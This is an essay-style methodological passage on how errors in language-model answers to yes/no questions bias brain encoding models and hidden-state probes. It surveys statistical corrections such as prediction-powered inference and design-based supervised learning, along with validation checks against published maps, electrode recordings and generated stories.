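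### When the answerer resembles the target

The target representation is often a language model's hidden states, in which case the answerer may be the same model or a closely related one. QA-Emb's prompts put the text before the question, and these models process text from left to right, so the hidden states for the text can't depend on the question. If one model is both answerer and target, and the prompt begins the same way in both cases, the model answers from the same hidden states that the researcher is studying. At temperature 0, those states and the question determine the answer, right or wrong, though a probe may not be able to recover it from a single layer.

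If the model that answers the questions treats notation as a sign of mathematics, a probe trained on its answers can score well by detecting notation in the hidden states. The probe's agreement with the answers then looks like strong evidence for a mathematics feature, even though both rely on the same shortcut. Distilled answers, which small classifiers compute from an embedding, have a similar circularity.

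A held-out test set doesn't reveal the shortcut if its labels come from the same source as the training labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains probes for concepts in language models. It used one model with one prompt to generate all its examples, and other prompted models to relabel them. The training and test examples came from the same generated data, and the paper acknowledges that this may make test accuracy slightly misleading.

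Using a different model as the answerer helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. In the second set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time, so switching to another company's model removes only a small part of the overlap.

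Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so for a question set the relevant measure is how often models err on the same texts. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this in one dataset, where they had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human score makes both models appear wrong in the same direction.

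*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence of correlated annotation errors, because a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong at the same time.

Models can make many different mistakes and still share far more mistakes than chance would produce. Yang and Wang found that leading models with over 60 per cent accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic multiple-choice questions. Two models that were each 70 per cent accurate and made independent errors would disagree on at least 42 per cent.

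None of these studies trained a probe on one model's wrong answers and tested it on another model's hidden states, so the claim that shared errors inflate probe scores is an inference. The closest evidence comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved less when the pair's mistakes overlapped more, with a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On items where the smaller model was wrong but training on correct labels would have produced the right answer, the larger models were still right 72 per cent of the time. This suggests that a learner can avoid reproducing errors that don't match anything in its own representation, although a probe is far less flexible than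 a fine-tuned model.

A model's hidden states may also contain the right answer when its reply is wrong. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) classifies requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether they need further processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change something in the world. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on reference labels got all three right for 94 per cent of requests, compared with 68 per cent when the model was asked directly after four examples. The comparison isn't like for like, since the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests. Still, a model's wrong answers aren't good evidence that its hidden states lack the distinction. A probe trained on those answers would learn the model's mistakes, even where a probe trained on human labels could learn the distinction.

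### Will stronger models solve the problem?

Singh and colleagues expect that accurate answers will probably become easier to get as language models improve. This is plausible for errors that come from limited ability, which probably include failing to tell chemistry from mathematics. The models that made this error date from 2024 or earlier and had no special prompt for the task. A current model given a definition of mathematics research could do much better, and researchers could check this on the existing dataset.

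How much a stronger answerer helps depends on which errors it removes. Suppose it makes half as many mistakes in the location example, missing 5 locations and wrongly answering yes for 45 scenery windows, so that accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent. The voxel that responds only to scenery now gets a location weight of 0.08 instead of 0.20, which is closer to the correct −0.10 but still has the wrong sign. If a new model removed only the random errors, the estimate could get worse, as Yang and Wang's simulation shows with more accurate annotators.

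Better models also can't settle questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a chemistry paper that proves a theorem counts as mathematics research. They can't recover words outside a ten-word window either. Models can still fail on questions that are clear to people, as they did on the loneliness dataset in Omar and colleagues' test.

As models improve, their remaining errors may also overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. They measured how much the models' mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets. Both studies are from 2025 and predate the current leading models.

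A stronger answerer can share fewer errors with the target in total, even if a larger proportion of its errors are shared. If an answerer is wrong on 20 per cent of texts and shares 30 per cent of those errors with the target, the shared errors affect 6 per cent of texts. A better one that is wrong on 5 per cent and shares 60 per cent of those errors affects 3 per cent. Singh and colleagues could therefore be right that the problem shrinks, even as a greater proportion of the remaining errors is systematic. Systematic errors would also be harder to detect, because a human check of 200 randomly chosen texts would find about 40 errors by the weaker answerer but only about 10 by the stronger one, too few to show what they have in common.

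### Finding systematic errors

If researchers suspect that a particular feature affects the answers, they can test it with *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. To test notation, they could take 100 chemistry abstracts and rewrite each one with the formulas in words. The correct answer to the mathematics question is no for both versions. If the answerer gives a yes for 70 of the originals and 15 of the rewritten texts, the difference of 55 percentage points estimates $\gamma$, the effect of notation on the probability of a yes, for these texts. Researchers can estimate $\beta$ with pairs that differ in field but have similar amounts of notation. The effect on a weight also depends on how common notation is in the study's own texts and how strongly the representation responds to it.

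Choo and colleagues used a related design to separate their categories from the subject of a request. They wrote 210 groups of eight requests. Each group covered a single scenario and had one request for every combination of the three properties. They kept each group entirely within the training, validation or test data. A question set could similarly use groups of windows that mention a location, scenery, both or neither.

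Minimal pairs are artificial, so researchers should also compare error rates across subgroups of ordinary texts. In the location example, specificity is 90 per cent overall, but 50 per cent for scenery windows and 100 per cent for other windows without a location. Human labels for 50 windows of each kind would be enough to reveal a difference this large. The other columns of the answer matrix can be used to define subgroups. However, with 35 questions there are 1,190 ways to split one question's errors by the answer to another, so some differences will arise by chance.

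The target representation can also define subgroups. Among windows with the same true answer, random errors should be equally common at high and low values of the voxel's response or hidden feature. A clear difference is direct evidence of systematic error. This check is more practical for embeddings and hidden states than for brain recordings, where noise would hide all but the strongest relations.

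*Word-level baselines* show how much of a probe's success requires more than the words in the text. The researcher trains a simple classifier on word counts to predict the same answers and compares its score with the probe's. In a study by Choo and colleagues, a baseline of single words and word pairs got all three properties right for 83 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 94 per cent for the Llama probes. They also tested 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a request that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. The baseline fell to 39 per cent on these requests, and the probes fell to 60 per cent. The probes had learned something that the word counts lacked, but their 34-point drop suggests that they also relied on surface cues.

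If a classifier trained on word counts does as well as the probe, the representation may still encode the concept, but the probe's score isn't evidence that it does. A word-count classifier can also help find features that nobody suspected. If trained on a human-labelled sample to predict the answerer's errors, it would pick out words such as "equation" or "valley" when they often appear in texts where the answerer wrongly says yes.

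Even simpler baselines are worth trying. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a rule based on length, and the rule scored higher in all 20 runs. The probes had also trained on some wrong labels, because the grading marked correct yes/no answers as incorrect when the model wrote "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no".

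## Statistical corrections for answer errors

Researchers can use human answers both to find an answerer's errors and to correct the estimates those errors distort. People answer a question about a random sample of the texts. The researcher uses this sample to estimate how much the answerer's errors shift the result, then adjusts the result from all the texts by that amount. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) treat combining a model's outputs with such a sample as necessary for valid inference when economists measure concepts in text.

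The available corrections differ in what they assume about the errors and in whether they work when the answers are the predictor, as in an encoding model, or the outcome, as in a probe.

### Corrections based on error rates

If the sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ are known, the true share of yes cases $p$ follows from the recorded share $q$:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the location example, the answerer says yes to 18 per cent of windows, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The formula gives 0.08 / 0.80, or the correct 10 per cent. When a property is rare, the corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If specificity were estimated from the human sample at 92 per cent, the corrected share would be 12.2 per cent, and at 88 per cent it would be 7.7 per cent.

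The same formula can correct a comparison between two groups of texts, such as the comparison a probe makes between texts in which a hidden feature is strong and texts in which it is weak. But the correction works only if the error rates are the same in both groups. In Yang and Wang's antibiotic simulation, the annotator that missed more adverse events with the new drug measured a true gap of 20 percentage points as about 8. Correcting both groups with the overall sensitivity of 84 per cent raises the gap only to about 9. Measuring the sensitivity separately for each drug recovers all 20 points, but a researcher would first have to suspect that the sensitivities differ.

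For an encoding model with one question, the correction divides the estimated weight by the attenuation factor. In the location example that is 0.24 / 0.49, which returns the true weight of 0.5. With several questions the correction reverses the mixing of weights:

$$w = \Sigma_{at}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{aa}\,\hat{w}$$

The covariances among recorded answers, $\Sigma_{aa}$, come from all the texts, while those between recorded and true answers, $\Sigma_{at}$, come from the human sample. *Regression calibration* gives the same result by replacing each recorded answer with the best estimate of the true one before fitting. With the location question alone, a recorded yes becomes 0.50 and a recorded no becomes 0.012.

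These slope corrections assume that the errors are unrelated to the response once the true answers are known. When scenery causes the false yes answers and the voxel responds only to scenery, the estimated location weight is 0.20, but the correct weight is −0.10. Dividing the estimate by 0.49 gives 0.40, which is further from the correct weight. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that regression calibration depends on this assumption even when a researcher has human labels that could make it unnecessary.

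### Corrections that measure the bias directly

Kluger and colleagues extend a method that Chen and Chen proposed in 2000, and call it *predict-then-debias*. It runs the same regression three times. One run uses the answerer's answers for the unlabelled texts. The other two use only the human-labelled sample, once with the answerer's answers and once with the human ones:

$$\hat{w} = \hat{w}^{\,a}_{\text{rest}} + \left(\hat{w}^{\,t}_{\text{sample}} - \hat{w}^{\,a}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

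For the scenery voxel, suppose people answer the location question for 1,000 of 150,000 windows, with these invented results:

| Windows | Answers | Location weight |
|---|---|---|
| 149,000 unlabelled | Answerer | 0.20 |
| 1,000 labelled | Answerer | 0.23 |
| 1,000 labelled | Human | −0.06 |

On the labelled windows, switching to human answers changes the weight by −0.29. Adding this to 0.20 gives −0.09, close to the correct −0.10. The correction doesn't require knowing that scenery was the cause, because with enough data the two estimates from the answerer's answers approach the same number, whatever its errors are, and cancel out.

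The method works when the answers are predictors, outcomes or both. Kluger and colleagues tested it on a regression of house prices on income, road density and nighttime brightness. Road density and brightness were estimated from daytime satellite images. In each of 10,000 simulations, 1,500 of 40,000 places had accurate measurements. The uncorrected regression consistently overestimated the effect of brightness. The corrected regression was approximately unbiased, and its estimates varied less than those from a regression on the 1,500 accurately measured places alone.

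How much the machine answers reduce the variance depends on the answerer. Multiplying both of the answerer's terms by a number $\omega$ keeps the estimate unbiased in large samples, and the researcher can choose $\omega$ to minimise the variance. If a voxel's response is mostly noise and the unlabelled windows are plentiful, the lowest variance is about $1 - r^2$ times that of the human labels alone, where $r$ is the correlation between recorded and true answers. In the location example, $r$ is 0.62, so 1,000 human-labelled windows combined with the machine answers give about the same precision as 1,640 human-labelled windows alone. When the property is rare, with a prevalence of 1 per cent, $r$ is 0.26 and the equivalent number is about 1,070, so the 149,000 machine answers add very little.

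*Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to averages, and to the loss, the average error that a model minimises when it is fitted. For a probe with weights $u$, the corrected loss is

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(a_i, u) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} \left[\ell(t_i, u) - \ell(a_i, u)\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the probe predicts one answer, $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ the number with human labels. No assumption about the errors is necessary.

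A probe's accuracy is an average, so the same correction applies. In the earlier mathematics example, a probe that detected only notation matched 96.5 per cent of the recorded answers. Suppose that on 500 human-labelled texts it matches 96 per cent of the answerer's answers and 79 per cent of the human ones. Subtracting this 17-point difference from 96.5 gives a corrected accuracy of 79.5 per cent, close to the true 80. The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone, so the answerer's answers add little precision here.

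Predictors are harder to correct this way. Kluger and colleagues warn that with error-prone predictors the corrected loss may no longer have the bowl shape that guarantees a valid solution. For example, a property might have 1 per cent prevalence while the answerer says yes to 10.8 per cent of all windows. In a sample of 100 windows, people might say yes to one and the answerer to 15. For a regression with one weight $w$ and no baseline, the coefficient of $w^2$ in the corrected squared error is 0.108 + 0.01 − 0.15 = −0.032. The loss therefore falls without limit as the weight grows, so no weight minimises it.

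### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct the individual answers before the regression. Let $g_i$ be a prediction of the true answer for text $i$, $\pi_i$ the probability of choosing that text for human labelling, and $R_i$ equal to 1 if people labelled it and 0 otherwise. The corrected answer is

$$\tilde{t}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(t_i - g_i)$$

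Suppose a window contains a location, the prediction is 0.3, and one window in ten gets a human label. If this window gets no label, its corrected answer stays at 0.3. If it gets one, the corrected answer is 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3. The average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, the true answer. This holds for any prediction, however biased, as long as the researcher knows the labeling probability $\pi_i$ and it is never zero. The prediction comes from a model trained on the answerer's answers and the human labels of other texts, because a model that had seen a text's own label would seem too accurate on that text.

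The 2023 paper covers only outcomes, so it suits probes, which predict the answers. An encoding model uses the answers as predictors, and corrected answers can't simply replace them because a regression also uses the squares of its predictors. For example, a corrected answer of 7.3 has a square of about 53, while the true answer of 1 has a square of 1. Egami and Shin give a version for predictors that corrects each text's contribution to the regression equations instead.

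Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one of them, a language model identified misinformation with 78 per cent accuracy. It misestimated how common each class was by 9 percentage points, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in 0.6 per cent of repetitions. Correcting the intervals with 100 human labels raised this to 96 per cent. The typical error after correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. On a toxicity task where the model was only 57 per cent accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone. The gain grows with the answerer's accuracy, and both models and prompts have improved since 2023.

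| Method | Corrects a predictor (encoding model) | Corrects an outcome (probe) | Needs random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate formula | No | Yes, in group comparisons | Yes, unless each group has its own error rates |
| Slope correction, regression calibration | Yes | No | Yes, given the true answers to all the questions |
| Prediction-powered inference | Not reliably | Yes | No |
| Predict-then-debias | Yes | Yes | No |
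| Design-based supervised learning | Yes, in the later version | Yes | No |

Software exists for most of these corrections. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the R packages dsl and pspa correct errors in both predictors and outcomes, while the Python package ppi_py corrects only errors in outcomes.

### Choosing which texts people label

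The methods that make no assumption about the answerer's errors rely on how text windows are sampled for human labelling. Every window needs a known chance of being labelled, but the chances don't have to be equal. Researchers can therefore sample the answerer's yes and no answers separately, as long as they weight each label by the number of windows it represents. If the answerer says yes to 27,720 of 154,000 windows, and people label 500 of these and 500 of the other 126,280, each label in the yes group represents about 55 windows and each label in the no group about 253.

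Labelling only the windows the answerer is least confident about breaks the rule, because the confident answers then have no chance of being checked. *Confidence-driven inference* avoids this by training a small model to predict where the answerer errs, sampling texts in proportion to the predicted error, and drawing 10 per cent of the sample uniformly so that every text can be selected.

Annotators shouldn't see the answerer's answers, and the correction should use labels that played no part in developing the prompt. The *Methodological Guide* advises using separate sets of labelled texts to write prompts, choose among them and measure the final accuracy, because the best-scoring prompt usually scored well partly by luck. Likewise, if a researcher tunes the prompt on the sample used for the correction, the answerer will make fewer errors there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too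 small.

All of these methods also treat the human answers as correct. If annotators count a description of a valley as a specific location, the corrected weight reflects that reading of the question.

### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* reports the largest test of what happens with and without corrections. It covers 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, with 13 million labels from 18 models. The largest models were Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers derived 2,361 hypotheses from these tasks, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with two logistic regressions, one using human labels and one using model labels,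 and compared which differences were significant. The label was always the outcome variable, so the results apply more directly to probes than to encoding models.

The conclusions were wrong in about 31 per cent of cases for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest. Each figure is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses with a significant difference in the human labels and one for hypotheses without. With GPT-4o, 26 per cent of the hypotheses without a significant difference became significant. Of the hypotheses with a significant difference, 32 per cent lost it and 4 per cent became significant in the opposite direction.

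Labels assigned at random produced false positives in only 8 per cent of cases. Since random errors rarely create a difference between groups, most of GPT-4o's false positives probably come from systematic errors. A p-value of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion, so some of the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, but they were still frequent far from it.

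Checking the labels gave little protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a combination of model and prompt with an F1 score of 93 per cent (F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value) still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. Labels that passed the alternative annotator test could also lead to wrong conclusions. The sizes of differences were less reliable than their signs. When GPT-4o's labels correctly produced a significant difference, its size was within 10 per cent of the size estimated from human labels in only 2.7 per cent of cases. This matters for interpretability because researchers rank questions by the size of their weights.

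The researchers then compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing the model's label with the human one wherever one existed left the false-positive rate at 30 to 38 per cent, far above the nominal 5 per cent. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. However, the corrections missed more differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

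A regression on 100 human labels alone had a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed or reversed differences at every significance threshold, and led to wrong conclusions in about 20 per cent of cases.

This seems to contradict Kluger and colleagues' proof that their corrected intervals are no wider than those from human labels alone, but the proof concerns large samples and a different method from the two in the comparison. The datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, and estimating a correction from a few hundred labels adds noise. The model labels may also have been too inaccurate to help much. A stronger model and more texts would favour the corrections, so the result is a better reason to report the human-only estimate next to the corrected one than to discard the machine answers.

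### Several answerers and no human labels

In August 2026, Egami and Shin proposed a method for researchers who have no reference answers. It needs at least three imperfect annotators, which can be language models, and estimates their error rates from the pattern of their agreement.

Three annotators answering the same yes/no question can produce eight patterns of answers. The pattern frequencies add up to one, so any seven determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence of true yes cases and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The frequencies determine these unknowns if the annotators err independently of one another given the true answer, and if each annotator's answers carry some information about it. The method also needs one annotator that says yes more often to true yes cases than to true no cases, because otherwise yes and no could be swapped.

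The estimated rates turn each annotator's answer into a corrected one:

$$M_j = \frac{a_j - (1 - Sp_j)}{Se_j + Sp_j - 1}$$

With 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, a yes becomes 1.125 and a no becomes −0.125. Over all 1,000 windows in the location example these average 0.10, the same result as the yes-rate formula. Egami and Shin combine three annotators as

$$H = M_1M_2 + M_1M_3 + M_2M_3 - 2M_1M_2M_3$$

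which also averages to the true answer and makes small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel. They then use $H$ in the equations of the regression, whether the label is a predictor or an outcome.

The method depends on the models' errors being independent. Suppose three models give identical answers in the location example, including the same 90 false yeses. All three then answer yes for 180 windows and no for the other 820. These answers perfectly fit a prevalence of 18 per cent and three annotators that never make a mistake, so the method corrects nothing.

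Egami and Shin weaken the assumption by letting the error rates vary with the text. The models' errors have to be independent only among texts with the same true answer and the same values on the other variables in the analysis, which can include a text embedding. If scenery misleads every model and the embedding captures scenery, the method can account for it. The method still fails when the models share a cause of error that none of these variables captures. Similar language models are likely to share such causes because they learn from overlapping data and often receive the same prompt. Kim and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even between models from different companies when the models rated résumés.

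The paper recommends using models from different families, drawing prompts at random from a pool, and including human annotators even if they are less accurate than the models. Models from one family can count as a single annotator. With four or more annotators there are more pattern frequencies than unknowns, so a bad fit can reveal a violation of the method's assumptions. A good fit is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because four identical models would also fit perfectly.

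In a simulation of political advertisements designed so that the errors were independent, the method's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8 per cent of the time with three annotators. With a majority vote of the same three, the intervals contained it 1.8 per cent of the time.

The test on real data used 1,412 online complaints in China and asked whether accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing affects the chance that a complaint is reported upward. The accusation was the predictor, as in an encoding model. Human labels for all the complaints gave a coefficient of −1.04. Labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 individually gave values from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method, which combined the three, gave −0.84, and design-based supervised learning with 500 human labels gave −1.28. In repeated resamples, the intervals contained the human-based value 86 per cent of the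 time with the new method and 98 per cent with design-based supervised learning. The new method did much better than single models, at 15 to 57 per cent, but fell short of 95 per cent, as would be expected if the two GPT models share some errors. Egami and Shin recommend collecting some human labels when there is serious doubt that the models' errors are independent.

### What brain and hidden-state studies would need

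These papers test the corrections on social science texts and satellite data, usually with one error-prone variable and a few others. A probe for one question on a collection of separate texts resembles that setting, and researchers could correct its measured accuracy today with a few hundred human answers. An encoding model of brain responses is much less similar to the settings these papers tested.

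Testing many voxels can greatly increase the number of human labels a study needs. Suppose the true answers to a question have a correlation of 0.1 with a voxel's response. If observations are independent, the study needs about 780 human-labelled ones for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this correlation. If it tests 100,000 voxels and limits the chance of any false positive to 5 per cent, it needs about 3,400. Using a language model whose answers have a correlation of 0.62 with the true answers lowers this to about 2,100. The corrections for all voxels also use the same labelled sample, so chance errors in that sample can shift a whole region of the map in one direction, and the shift can look like a real pattern.

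The predictor for each time point in the scan blends the answers for five or six overlapping windows, so annotators would have to answer for all of them to give its true value. Labelling 2,100 time points on 35 questions would take about 420,000 answers from each annotator, before counting the earlier windows that the time-lagged predictors need. For questions about what a text mentions, annotators could mark the relevant words once in a transcript, and a program could then work out the answers for every window. Neighbouring time points also resemble each other, so the sample should consist of whole stretches of story. Kluger and colleagues provide confidence intervals for samples drawn in clusters like this, though the intervals depend on having enough separate stretches.

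Correlated questions make the estimates unstable. The slope correction inverts a matrix of covariances between recorded and true answers, and near-duplicates such as QA-Emb's two location questions make that matrix almost impossible to invert reliably. Predict-then-debias has to fit a regression on all the questions using only the labelled sample. Ordinary regression can't do this with 674 questions and fewer than 675 observations. Even with 35 questions, a property with 1 per cent prevalence would appear only about twice in 200 windows.

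A ridge penalty would make the fit possible but distort the correction. If the penalty halves a weight fitted to 1,000 windows, it shrinks a weight fitted to 149,000 windows by less than 1 per cent. In the scenery example, the correction would then be about −0.15 instead of −0.29, and the final weight would have the wrong sign, at 0.05 instead of −0.09. Scaling the penalty to the number of windows would fix this mismatch, but the result would estimate the penalised weight rather than the unpenalised one. An elastic net adds another problem, because the three regressions may keep different questions. A more practical design would select the questions on one set of stories, then label stretches of other stories and estimate a few chosen weights there without a penalty.

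## Testing a claim with evidence that does not rest on the same answers

Researchers can also test a claim about a brain region against evidence gathered without the answer matrix. Singh and colleagues did this for QA-35, their 35-question encoding model. They treated each question's weights across the brain as a map and compared it with maps from other sources.

| Compared with | Participants | Average correlation | Individual questions |
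|---|---|---|---|
| Maps from published brain studies | 3 | 0.17 | 26 of 27 positive |
| Responses to purpose-written stories, whole cortex | 1 | 0.16 | 33 of 35 positive |
| The same responses, best-predicted 1% of voxels | 1 | 0.43 | 8 of 35 significant |
| Weights from the other two participants | 3 | 0.30 | 35 of 35 significant |

All four averages are positive, and Singh and colleagues report that those in the first, second and fourth rows are significantly above zero. How much evidence each average provides about the answers depends on what its comparison shares with the original analysis.

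### Maps from published studies

The published maps come from Neurosynth, a database that links keywords in the abstracts of brain imaging papers to the brain coordinates those papers report. Singh and colleagues searched its keywords by hand and found a plausible match for 27 of the 35 questions. They compared the maps over the 10 per cent of voxels that QA-35 predicted best. Some matches are loose, which probably lowers the correlations. For example, papers tagged "time" may be about timing a movement rather than hearing about time.

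Comparing the map with Neurosynth could expose a gross error, because Neurosynth doesn't depend on any language model's answers. If the answerer reversed the answers to a question, the map would have the wrong sign. If a column tracked an unrelated topic, its weights would probably be high in the wrong places.

Smaller errors are much harder to see. In the location example, suppose scenery causes all the false yes answers and location is the only question. The estimated map is then 0.49 times the map of true location effects plus 0.39 times the map of scenery effects. If those two maps are unrelated and equally strong, the estimated map still has a correlation of 0.78 with the true location map. If a published map had a correlation of 0.20 with the true location map and none with the scenery map, its correlation with the estimated map would be 0.16. Nobody could tell from the 0.16 that some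 answers were wrong without knowing that correct answers would have given 0.20.

With one question, random errors in the answers multiply the weight in every voxel by the same factor. A correlation between maps does not depend on scale, so it cannot detect these errors.

A stricter test would compare each question's map with all 27 keyword maps. The location question's map should match the "place" map better than it matches the maps for speech or emotion keywords. It should also match the "place" map better than a scenery question's map does, which is hard because the brain's place regions also respond to scenes.

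### Agreement between participants

To compare participants, Singh and colleagues aligned the three brains to a standard template and correlated each person's weights with the average of the other two. The maps agreed most for questions about communication and about visual concepts.

This comparison can reveal weights that reflect noise in one person's recording, but not an error in the answers, because the participants' maps share those answers.

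Even meaningless answers would produce some agreement between two people's maps. Suppose coin flips replaced the answers to one question. By chance, some of the yeses would fall on moments when a voxel responds strongly, so the voxel would get a small weight. Another person who hears the same story tends to respond at the same moments, so the same voxel in that person's brain would tend to get a weight of the same sign. In a simple regression, the expected correlation between the two maps is roughly the average correlation between the two people's responses. If that average were 0.1, coin flips would give maps that correlate at about 0.1. The observed correlation of 0.30 should therefore be compared with the correlation that scrambled answers produce, which may be above zero.

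### Electrode recordings

Singh and colleagues also fitted the 35 questions to recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine other people, who had listened to the same 30-minute podcast. The recordings were made with electrocorticography (ECoG), which measures electrical activity directly from the brain and follows it much faster than fMRI. The answerer applied each question to a single word, to 1.5 seconds of speech and to 3 seconds, which gave 105 columns of answers. The fitted model combined these columns with acoustic features.

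Across electrode locations, the weights correlated with the fMRI weights significantly more than permuted versions did (p = 0.0008), and the agreement was stronger among the best-predicted electrodes. A few questions had negative correlations, including those about journeys and visual scenes. Singh and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to poor electrode coverage of the relevant areas.

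The people, the story and the measurement all differ here, so the comparison can expose errors specific to the original stories. For example, if the answerer mistakes a character called Paris for the city, it won't repeat that mistake on a podcast that doesn't include her. But an answerer that habitually mistakes scenery for a location will do so in both the stories and the podcast, and this shared error can make the two maps agree.

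Samuel Nastase adds in *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (2026) that QA-35 without the acoustic features is among the weakest models on the electrode data. A model that predicts poorly has noisy weights, so the negative correlations are weak evidence against those questions.

### Generative causal testing

The purpose-written stories are the strongest of these checks, because they change what the participant reads instead of waiting for a topic to come up. They use a method called *generative causal testing*, which Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, developed for encoding models built on a language model's hidden states. For one voxel, the method works as follows:

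1. The encoding model predicts the voxel's response to a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words, and the researchers keep the phrases with the highest predictions.
2. GPT-4 summarises these phrases as short candidate explanations, such as "food preparation". The researchers keep the candidate whose newly generated example phrases get the highest predictions.
3. GPT-4 writes a story in which each paragraph centres on the explanation for a different voxel.
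4. The participant reads the story in the scanner, and the researchers compare the voxel's response during its own paragraph with its average response during the others.

Antonello and colleagues tested 17 voxels in each of three people. The response rose for 41 of the 51 voxels, and the average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations.

QA-35 needed only the last two steps because each question already names a property. Singh and colleagues prepared two hours of stories with paragraphs that each emphasised one question, and recorded one participant's responses. Where an explanation from the earlier study roughly matched a question, they reused that participant's earlier responses.

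The result for the best-predicted 1 per cent of voxels needs careful interpretation because voxels aren't independent. If these 943 voxels were independent, a correlation of 0.43 would be about 13 standard errors above zero, and far more than eight questions should have reached significance. The method also makes the voxels more dependent on each other. Nastase says that Singh and colleagues compressed them into 100 components, as in QA-Emb, so every weight map is a combination of at most 100 patterns. He also asks what the permutation test permutes, which affects how to interpret the p-values.

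The stories can reveal when the model's answers about location actually track dialogue, because paragraphs about locations wouldn't raise the response of voxels that respond to dialogue. They are less likely to reveal when the answers track scenery. A paragraph about a specific location usually describes it, so it would also activate voxels that respond only to scenery.

Separating two topics requires stories that contain one without the other, much like minimal pairs. Antonello and colleagues did this for three related topics in the brain's place regions. For some paragraphs, they told GPT-4 to avoid specific names such as New York. In one participant, location names raised the response of the retrosplenial cortex more than that of the other two regions, while directions still raised the response of all three. In another experiment, they requested stories about relationships without dialogue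 or introspection, and found that these topics produced different activation patterns once separated.

A language model also wrote the stories, and a language model given another prompt checked that the paragraphs matched their explanations. If GPT-4 and the answerer both treat an unnamed valley as a specific location, the "location" paragraphs will contain valleys, and the map will appear correct. People could check this at little cost by answering all 35 questions about every paragraph, which would also show which other properties each paragraph contains. With four paragraphs per question, each annotator would give 4,900 answers.

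A model can pass this kind of test without accurate answers to questions. Antonello and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Eng1000, the older model based on word statistics, by matching each explanation to a single word, such as "place" for locations. In the participant who had read six stories, the weights correlated with the responses at 0.25 on average over the best-predicted tenth of voxels. In a participant who had read two stories, the average correlation was 0.09, which was not significant. A model can therefore identify the broad topic without any yes/no answers, so success with QA-35 is only modest evidence that its answers are right.

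### Voxels that respond to journeys

Nastase likes the study and generally believes its results. His main objection would stand even if every answer were correct.

Nastase describes the method as a recipe in which a researcher picks an intuitive idea such as a journey, turns it into a question, and, given enough brain data, gets a map of the brain's "journey" parts. He accepts that some voxels will respond somewhat more when a story describes a journey, but doubts that the word "journey" helps to explain why they do or what they are doing. He sees the same weakness in decades of experiments that assigned each brain area a topic, and thinks QA-35 takes that approach almost to absurdity.

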